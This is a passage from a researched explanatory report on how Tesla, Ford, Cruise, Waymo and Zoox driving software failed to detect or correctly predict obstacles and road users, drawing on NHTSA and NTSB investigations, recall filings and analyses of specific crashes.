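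NHTSA's explanation is close to the one Ford gave the NTSB. IoT World Today's *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech* quotes the agency on the potential for "false detection of stationary objects at long distances" above 62 mph and on weaker performance in poor light. NHTSA wrote that difficulty detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions and in several near misses. Automotive Dive summarized this as a finding that Ford's safety systems were to blame, but NHTSA's wording was more cautious. The agency did not say whether the car failed to detect the vehicles or detected them with too little confidence.

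These limitations may or may not amount to a defect. Ford says its balance between false alarms and missed vehicles is consistent with the rest of the industry. If so, a finding against BlueCruise could affect other carmakers that use similar sensors. The investigation was still open in February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that NHTSA had declined to comment on another Ford crash because of it.

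In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for driver-assistance systems, including maximum speeds based on what each system can do. Ford's hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, even though the system's cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles above 65 mph and Ford did not expect its emergency braking to recognize them at highway speed in the dark.

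## What have the Tesla investigations found about obstacles the car did not respond to?

Years before the Ford cases, the NTSB investigated four crashes in which a Tesla drove into a large obstacle without braking. In each, the driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines adaptive cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. The drivers in Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach died, and nobody was hurt in Culver City.

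| Crash | Obstacle | Impact speed (mph) | What the NTSB found in the car's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Truck and trailer crossing the road | 74 | No sign that the software identified the truck; no warning |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Fire truck parked in the lane | 31 | Stationary object detected 0.49 seconds before impact, with a warning |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Damaged crash attenuator | 71 | Attenuator not detected; the car sped up from 62 mph in the last three seconds; no warning |
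| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Truck and trailer crossing the road | 69 | Truck not consistently detected or tracked; no warning |

### Two trucks, a fire truck and a barrier

The Williston car, a 2015 Model S, hit the trailer of a truck turning left across the highway on a clear, dry day. NHTSA reconstructed the crash and concluded that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds, long enough for a car at 74 mph to travel about 760 feet. Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, said in 2016 that its emergency braking was built to prevent rear-end collisions and did not yet cover vehicles crossing the car's path. Tesla instead said that the camera had not distinguished the trailer's white side from the bright sky, and that on radar the trailer looked like an overhead sign, which the software ignored to avoid braking falsely.

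In Mobileye's account, the software was not built to recognize the side of a truck as something to brake for. Tesla's account was that the radar received a usable echo, but a filter meant to prevent phantom braking removed it. The NTSB found only that the software had registered the truck as neither a moving hazard nor a stationary object, which is consistent with both accounts.

Almost three years later, a 2018 Model 3 hit another crossing truck in Delray Beach, about ten seconds after its driver had switched on Autosteer. Tesla told the NTSB that the car's collision warning and AEB were not designed to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. This time the camera system may have picked up something, since the NTSB wrote that it did not "consistently" detect and track the truck as an object or a threat. That is the only hint in the four cases that the software's perception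 of an obstacle was unstable, as it was in Tempe. The NTSB did not publish a line-by-line log, so readers cannot tell when the truck first appeared in the data or how often the software lost it.

In the Culver City crash, the Model S was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in slow traffic. Three to four seconds before impact, that vehicle changed lanes, a manoeuvre known as a cut-out, and revealed a fire truck parked with its emergency lights on. The cruise control detected no vehicle ahead and accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. Assuming steady acceleration, the car was roughly 40 metres from the fire truck when the other vehicle left the lane, and it could have stopped from 21 mph in about 7 metres of hard braking. The software did not detect the truck until the car was about 7 metres away and travelling at 31 mph, when hard braking could have made the crash less severe but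 not prevented it.

Tesla's owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The Culver City car was traveling well below that speed, so its failure is harder to attribute to long range than Ford's failure in Philadelphia.

In Mountain View, a Model X left its lane and entered the wedge of pavement between a highway and an exit, with a concrete barrier at its end. Faded lane markings contributed to the steering error. The crash attenuator, a crushable metal cushion in front of the barrier, had collapsed in another crash 11 days earlier, and the state had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's collision avoidance systems were not designed to detect an attenuator. The software consistently treated the wedge as an empty lane and accelerated towards the 75 mph the driver had set.

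The NTSB named the driver's inattention and over-reliance on Autopilot in all four probable causes. It also criticized Tesla each time for a design that let drivers stop paying attention. In the two truck crashes, it blamed the truck drivers for failing to give way. The Mountain View probable cause was the only one to include an action by the software, which steered the car out of its lane because of "system limitations". In the other three crashes, the NTSB treated the failure to respond to the obstacle as a known limit of the product that the driver was supposed to make up for.

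These crashes are not good evidence about Teslas sold today. The Williston and Culver City cars had a single forward camera with Mobileye's software, plus radar. The other two had eight cameras with Tesla's own image software, plus radar. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Its more advanced product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now uses a network trained to turn camera images into driving commands. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for the version given to early users in November 2026, in which Tesla promises better detection of road debris, small animals and chains.

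This type of crash continued, however, in cars built after Tesla began to drop radar. In July 2023, a 2023 Model Y whose driver was using Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, and the driver died. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

### The 956 Autopilot crashes

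The Warrenton crash was part of a much larger NHTSA investigation. The agency opened it in August 2021 because Teslas using Autopilot kept hitting stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier crashes (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022).

By June 2022, NHTSA had examined 16 Tesla collisions with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Forward collision warnings came on just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

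These 16 crashes are the best fleet evidence about perception, because a collision warning means that the software had identified an obstacle. In most of them, as in Culver City, the software detected the emergency vehicle, but only when little or no time was left. NHTSA did not publish data showing whether the software had earlier, weaker detections that a lower confidence threshold could have turned into warnings.

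The agency then widened its review to every crash in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two groups:

- 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, which investigators studied in detail using onboard video, event data recorders and logs.
- 510 crashes from August 2022 to August 2023, which companies had to report under the 2021 standing order. For these, investigators relied mostly on Tesla's written descriptions, with video and logs for only some.

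NHTSA set aside 489 of these 956 crashes. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation, explains that the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The agency's table of counts shows that the 489 also include 75 crashes involving the test version of FSD. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. In most of the others, the car left the road, 145 times on a slippery surface and 111 times after the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently unintentionally.

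All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA attributes 49 injuries to the 211 frontal crashes, but its table counts injuries only for the 143 in the detailed group, so the true number of injuries is probably higher.

For 109 of those 143 crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
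|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds, well over twice the distance it needs for an emergency stop. In 82% of the crashes for which NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

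This measure is how long a person could have seen the hazard. A stopped truck that a person can see for eight seconds may be a few pixels in a camera image for the first three, and NHTSA did not say when the software first detected each hazard. It wrote only that Autopilot had encountered circumstances beyond its ability to detect objects or plan a path, without distinguishing between the two. In its formal finding, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers' attention with extensive control of the car, which produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

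Tesla holds the driver responsible. AP (2024) reported that the company tells owners that Autopilot cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA did not dispute this duty, but it found that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own monitoring requirements, so Tesla's system had classed them as attentive even though they then failed to brake for a hazard in plain view. It also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. For example, when a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed automatically.

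### What a collection of crashes leaves out

The 956 cases are a sample of crashes, and a crash with a driver-assistance system usually requires both the system and the driver to fail. Suppose that Autopilot fails to respond to 1,000 stopped vehicles, and that 990 drivers are watching and brake in time, while the other ten are not watching and crash. A review of the ten crashes would correctly find an inattentive driver in every one, but it would miss 99% of the software's failures, because no one reports a stopped vehicle that the driver avoided.

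For the same reason, the finding that 54% of hazards were visible for five seconds or more does not give the chance that Autopilot will miss such a hazard. To calculate that chance, NHTSA would have needed to know how many visible hazards Autopilot met and how many it handled. The sample shows that these failures happened many times on real roads, on all models and hardware versions, but not how often they happened per encounter.

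The sample also omits some relevant crashes. Tesla receives crash data from a car only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and largely only when an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device has fired. According to NHTSA, an airbag deployed in only 18% of the crashes reported to police in 2021. The agency found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla's data link had missed. It therefore did not simply compare Tesla's crash rates with those of other manufacturers, but also relied on its review of what happened in each crash.

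Some crash reports wrongly implicate Tesla's driver-assistance systems. After a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that FSD was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). NHTSA excluded 81 crashes from its review because Autopilot was either not fully engaged or unrelated to the crash.

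For the first quarter of 2024, when NHTSA was finishing its investigation, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 955,000 miles driven without it. This eightfold difference does not measure Autopilot's effect, because the two figures cover different kinds of driving. Tesla designed Autopilot for limited-access highways, where crashes per mile are much less frequent than on city streets, and the figure without Autopilot includes city driving. Tesla also generally counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed.

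Even a fair comparison of crash rates would measure the driver and the software together. A car whose software misses many stopped vehicles can have a low crash rate if its drivers notice nearly all of them in time. Tesla's figures therefore help show whether people who use Autopilot crash more often, which NHTSA did not claim, but not how often Autopilot fails to detect an obstacle. NHTSA's cases don't show that frequency either, though they give some evidence of how Autopilot fails.

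### A recall aimed at the driver

On 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its vehicles in the United States that had Autopilot. Its defect notice made clear that it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek (2024), but it agreed to add warnings by a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

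- An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
- Stricter checks on attention when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs off the highway.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings.
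- Larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

If these work, it will be by making the driver more likely to notice a stopped vehicle and brake for it. They do not change how the software detects the vehicle or when it brakes.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons, including 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six were on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override of the steering. NHTSA recorded no injuries in the 20 crashes. When its test centre blocked the driver-monitoring camera, it found no difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the update. The one-pull setting was also off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change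 it back while driving.

NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month. At that rate, it would have expected about 75 between the recall and the new inquiry, but it counted 20. The comparison is uncertain because the count of 20 was preliminary, crash reports arrive late, and cars received the update gradually. In its May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, with and without the update, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

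Tesla had delivered the update to 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers now watch the road more. Timelines of the Tesla investigations, such as the one in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), still list the opening of the inquiry but no result.

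The article was prompted by a crash on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove through cones and flares closing a freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in November, using federal records with much of the detail blacked out.

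### When the cameras are blinded

Since Tesla dropped radar, its cars have depended on cameras to detect what is ahead. If low sun washes out the image, the software may miss a vehicle in the lane. Without radar data to check the images against, it has to detect from the images alone that they are unreliable.

When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in 2021, it built software that is supposed to recognize poor visibility and alert the driver, who can then take over. NHTSA calls it the degradation detection system. If it is too sensitive, it will interrupt drivers unnecessarily, for example on sunny evenings, and if it is not sensitive enough, the car will keep driving in poor visibility without warning them.

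NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. FSD, which Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers on city streets as well as highways but is still a driver-assistance system. The agency set out to determine whether FSD could detect and respond to conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation does not cover ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can generally deal with.

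On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, as it had done with BlueCruise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million when the investigation began, and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it.

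If the software tracked a car ahead and then lost it as the road curved into the sun, it had good evidence a moment earlier that something was there. A designer could use that evidence, for example by slowing the car when a tracked vehicle vanishes without having left the lane. If the software never detected the vehicle, it has no such evidence, and only the degradation detector can help. NHTSA did not publish how many crashes involved a vehicle that the software lost and how many involved one it never detected.

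The fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency was also concerned that the updated version fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly.

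This is a concern and not yet a finding of a defect. The evidence has the same weakness as in the Autopilot case, because nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles are little evidence of the risk per mile. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, which the agency thinks may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has since added six more recent incidents to its analysis. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgrade.

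On 2 July 2026, NHTSA followed up with a 24-part request for documents and data, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request is not evidence of a defect either, but it describes two design changes that had drawn little attention. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow alert is easier to miss, particularly for someone who is not looking at the screen, but it is also less annoying if the alert is often wrong. NHTSA asked what tests and measurements supported the change.

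The other is an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone, and asked for all related emails, test records and safety assessments. The agency has not published the document's contents, so it is unclear whether it is an argument for keeping radar, a description of a single test or something else.

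NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would show more about what the software can perceive than anything published so far. An engineer could use them to calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop in time for an object it detects. The agency also requested monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it could use to calculate rates. It gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply.

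In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. This seems to give the software the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, in which bright areas lose their detail. That could well help against low sun, but it seems unlikely to help much in thick fog or dust, where little light from the vehicle ahead reaches the camera. NHTSA asked for the test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether the change would have improved detection in each crash.

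Tesla says the driver is responsible for actively supervising both FSD and Autopilot. It advertises on its website that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote that it does not make the car autonomous. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 such statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by posting that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Juries can also weigh such statements, and in August 2025 one in Florida found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019.

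Supervising the car in glare is harder than the instruction suggests. A driver with sunglasses on and the visor down may see the road fairly well while the car's cameras do not. That driver has no reason to think the software has lost the vehicle ahead, especially if it was following that vehicle correctly a minute earlier. Unless the car gives an alert, the driver finds out only when the car fails to slow down, and by then much of the braking distance is gone.

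In its November 2026 release notes, Tesla claimed a 25-fold improvement in FSD's rate of "critical" interventions. Tesla also said that driver monitoring would work more often for people in hats and sunglasses and would be less strict in the faster driving profiles.

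## What happened when driverless cars held a wrong belief with confidence?

The drivers in the Ford and Tesla crashes were supposed to notice what the software missed. A driverless car has nobody in that role, so a wrong belief that lasts a second or two can lead directly to a wrong manoeuvre. When a company decides that such an error is a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA, even if the remedy is a software update that its cars already have. The companies write these reports themselves, keep them short and include no logs, but the reports are often the only official account of what the software got wrong. The cases below come from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and from Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

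### Motion that did not happen

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then slowed down. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Recalls* called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable.

The car at first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus pulled out, the rear section hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software then assumed that the front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The rear section was in plain view and slowing, but the software predicted its motion from that assumption, and the car braked too late.

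It makes sense for software to keep track of hidden objects, since a child who walks behind a parked van is still there. Cruise's software also correctly modeled the bus as two connected halves that could bend relative to each other. Its mistake was to estimate the motion of the half it could measure from a guess about the half it could not. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history too readily, whereas Cruise's software kept using a movement that had already ended.

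The error arose only if the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section going out of view, which suggests that the software stopped relying on the hidden section after that. Cruise had introduced the faulty feature in a release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. Two days after the collision, it updated the software on all 300 affected cars. Its filing said the problem would not recur but gave no details of the change.

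Waymo's software also mispredicted a vehicle with two connected parts. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards along the middle turning lane. The pickup trailed at an angle, with part of it in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

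Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle was steered to one side. A pickup towed backwards has its steered wheels at the back, which would explain why the pickup in this case was at an angle to the tow truck. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) blamed the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two. Neither account gives the path the software predicted. A vehicle at an angle to its lane is normally turning or changing lanes, so the software may have expected the pickup to move out of the way.

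A vehicle changing lanes straightens up after a few seconds, but the pickup stayed at an angle for as long as the truck towed it, so the misleading cue persisted. Both Waymo cars were also closing on it slowly, which should have given the software time to measure that it was travelling straight ahead. As with the "bicycle" in Tempe, the software seems to have given more weight to an assumption about where such an object would go than to its recorded movement. The second collision also shows how a mistake can recur across a driverless fleet. All the cars run much the same software, so if one consistently misreads a scene, the next to meet it will probably do the same. Waymo updated its 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

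Zoox attributed one of its crashes to an overconfident prediction. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a passenger car slowly approached the path of an empty Zoox robotaxi at a right angle. According to Claims Journal (2025), the Zoox software expected the car to keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right. The car stopped to give way instead, and the two collided. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox wrote that above 40 mph its vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of the other vehicle's behaviour and be unable to avoid a collision.

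A car that slowly approaches a road at a right angle may pull out or may stop, and software that predicts only one of these can plan a manoeuvre that works only if the prediction is right. Uber's plan to steer round a "stationary" pedestrian likewise depended on the pedestrian staying still. Zoox's recall covered 270 vehicles, and according to NHTSA (2025), the company had updated all the driverless ones on public roads by 17 April.

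Wrong predictions can also make a car brake when it should not. In December 2022 NHTSA began investigating Cruise after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to a road user approaching fast from behind, who then hit it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three possible reasons: the software could mispredict the path of the road user behind, the sensors were less precise at such short range, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed hazard ahead. Zoox (2025) reported a similar crash in Las Vegas, in which a motorcycle hit the back of a test car that had braked "unnecessarily hard" for a cyclist beside it.

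### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The best-documented driverless case is a Cruise crash that severely injured a pedestrian. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, but blacked out large parts of Exponent's to protect confidential business information. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and interviews with Cruise's engineers. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines from the two reports.

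At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic made her stop. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then drove forward with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled.

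| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened | What the Cruise software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | 5.5 | She entered the crosswalk | Tracked her as a pedestrian, predicted that she would cross the car's lane, and kept accelerating |
| 5.3 before | 13.5 | She left the car's lane and entered the Nissan's | Went on tracking both her and the Nissan |
| 4.8 before | About 15 | She was about to stop in front of the Nissan | Predicted paths for the two that conflicted, but did not check for a collision between them |
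| 2.9 before | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Predicted that neither would enter the car's lane |
| 2.0 before | 17.6 | The Nissan was carrying her | Dropped her track, then labelled and tracked her only intermittently |
| 0.78 before | 18.4 | She landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Did not brake |
| 0.41 before | About 19 | She lay in the lane | Predicted an imminent collision |
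| 0.25 before | 19.1 | She lay in the lane | Sent commands to brake and steer right, because the space ahead was occupied |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hit her | Registered a collision, but placed it on the car's side |
| 1.78 after | 0 | The car stopped with her underneath | Began to pull over 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 after | Up to 7.7 during the pull-over | The car was dragging her | Registered a wheel fault and began to stop |
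| 8.8 after | 0 | The car came to rest | |

The software's first prediction about the pedestrian was correct, because she cleared the lane well before the car arrived. Koopman still objects to the car more than doubling its speed in the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. Californian law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. NHTSA was also looking into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians in general. It had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

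At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan conflicted. But the software compared each path only with the car's own route, so it did not treat a collision between two other road users as a hazard. Until after the Nissan had hit her, it kept predicting that neither would enter the car's lane. According to Koopman, some Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical".

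### Could the Cruise car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid touching the pedestrian, which was just when she landed in its lane. Koopman takes this to mean that the car had enough time to stop, but that is true only if it reacted instantly, and even fast software needs a few readings to register someone who has just fallen off another car's roof. The car could still have hit her less hard, since it took about half a second to send the braking command and had slowed by only 0.5 mph at impact. Cruise wrote in its recall filing that the car had "braked aggressively" before contact, but Koopman reads the acceleration data as showing braking above 0.5 g only after the impact.

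If the software had treated the Nissan's collision as a warning, the car would have had much more time to brake. Going by the speeds in the timeline, when the Nissan hit her, the car was about 23 metres from where it would later hit her. It could have stopped within that distance by braking steadily at about 1.3 metres per second squared, which is gentler than normal braking for a traffic light.

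Exponent concluded otherwise, writing that the crash "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This seems inconsistent with its own figures, because more than two seconds passed between the Nissan's collision and the last moment for braking. The conclusion would make sense for a human driver, since Exponent allows a person 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which would use up all the time available. But software does not need 2 seconds to react. Cruise blacked out much of this chapter, so Exponent may have had reasons that the public cannot see. Exponent did say that the software's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the lane was a contributing factor.

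The software's classification of the pedestrian became unstable about a second after the Nissan hit her, and was last correct 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. This mattered less than the label changes in Tempe because Cruise's software braked for any occupied space ahead, on the assumption that a person might be there. After a collision, it also treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. Exponent therefore ruled out the changing label as a cause of the car's behavior after impact. The software's error about her position did more harm.

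### How the car read a frontal collision as a side impact

Cruise's collision detection software had to work out what the car had hit, on which side and how badly, then choose a response. To find the side, it looked up where the object had been just before contact. By then the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors. They could detect only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. Her recorded position was therefore wrong, so the software placed her beside the car.

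The software registered that it had hit something and that the object might be a person. Its only error was to classify the frontal collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Because of that error, it instead selected a pullover into the outermost lane, a manoeuvre intended to get a car out of traffic.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so a correct map would have given it little reason to move. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car moved only because the software had both the side and the lane edge wrong. Exponent called the error about the side the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

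The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible in the left wide-angle camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. Traction control came on 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the car's movement. The published timeline does not show the software using any of this to reconsider where she was.

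A check unrelated to pedestrians stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software took for a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet without this check. Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second and had set off again before they connected.

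Even if the woman had been beside the car, driving off a twentieth of a second after hitting a person would have been dangerous. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would not have continued without investigating. Cruise blacked out the tables that linked each kind of collision to a response, so its reasons for treating a side impact as safe to drive away from are unknown. Exponent was not asked to review Cruise's safety systems as a whole.

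On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise wrote that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have stayed still after the collision in this crash. Cruise did not claim in the filing that the update would have prevented the collision itself, and an update to collision detection would not make the car brake sooner for someone thrown into its lane.

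In 2025, Zoox found a related weakness in its own software. When moving slowly or stopped, its cars could lose track of a pedestrian or other unprotected road user right beside them (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). Zoox argued that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and notify its remote staff. Cruise's car also detected its impact, but it acted without waiting for a person to check.

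### Objects that seemed harmless to hit

A driverless car's software has to estimate how much harm hitting an object would do, because a car that braked for everything would stop for drifting leaves and plastic bags. Waymo calls its estimate a damage score. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Its speed was 8 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7794*, a copy of the crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA.

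Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- Perception had given the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

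The software therefore had an entry for the pole and rated it as something that would do little damage. The filing does not explain how a pole got this score. In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, Koopman asked how the error had survived reviews, simulation and road tests. He guessed that the car would have had no trouble driving down the middle of the alley. This fits Waymo's conditions, because a wrong score has no effect until the car plans a path through the object. Waymo's cars could have passed many poles with low scores without anyone noticing.

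Waymo changed how its software responds to poles and added the missing road edges to its map. All 672 affected cars had both updates by 6 June 2024. If the map is correct, a hard edge on it keeps the car away from a pole whatever the pole's damage score, even if perception makes the same mistake again.

Waymo's cars also hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In May 2024 NHTSA asked the company about seven such collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of them injured anyone. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributed the collisions to how its software had detected the object or responded to it. It did not say how many of the 16 had each cause, so some cars may have missed a barrier, which is easier to do with a thin chain than with a gate, while others detected one and drove on.

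According to Waymo, its November 2024 software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but it gave no figures in the filing. The last known collision happened while Waymo was still installing that software, and it is unclear from the filing whether the car involved already had it. Waymo had identified the problem before NHTSA asked about it, and filed the recall for 1,212 cars in May 2025.

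### Filings from late 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus started moving again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus and should move.

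Based on the filing, the cars appear to have recognized the school buses correctly, since they stopped for them, but they wrongly calculated that they were blocking the buses. As with Cruise's articulated bus, a change to the prediction software introduced the error, which was discovered on public roads. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. The fix works even if the software still sometimes miscalculates whether the car is blocking the bus.

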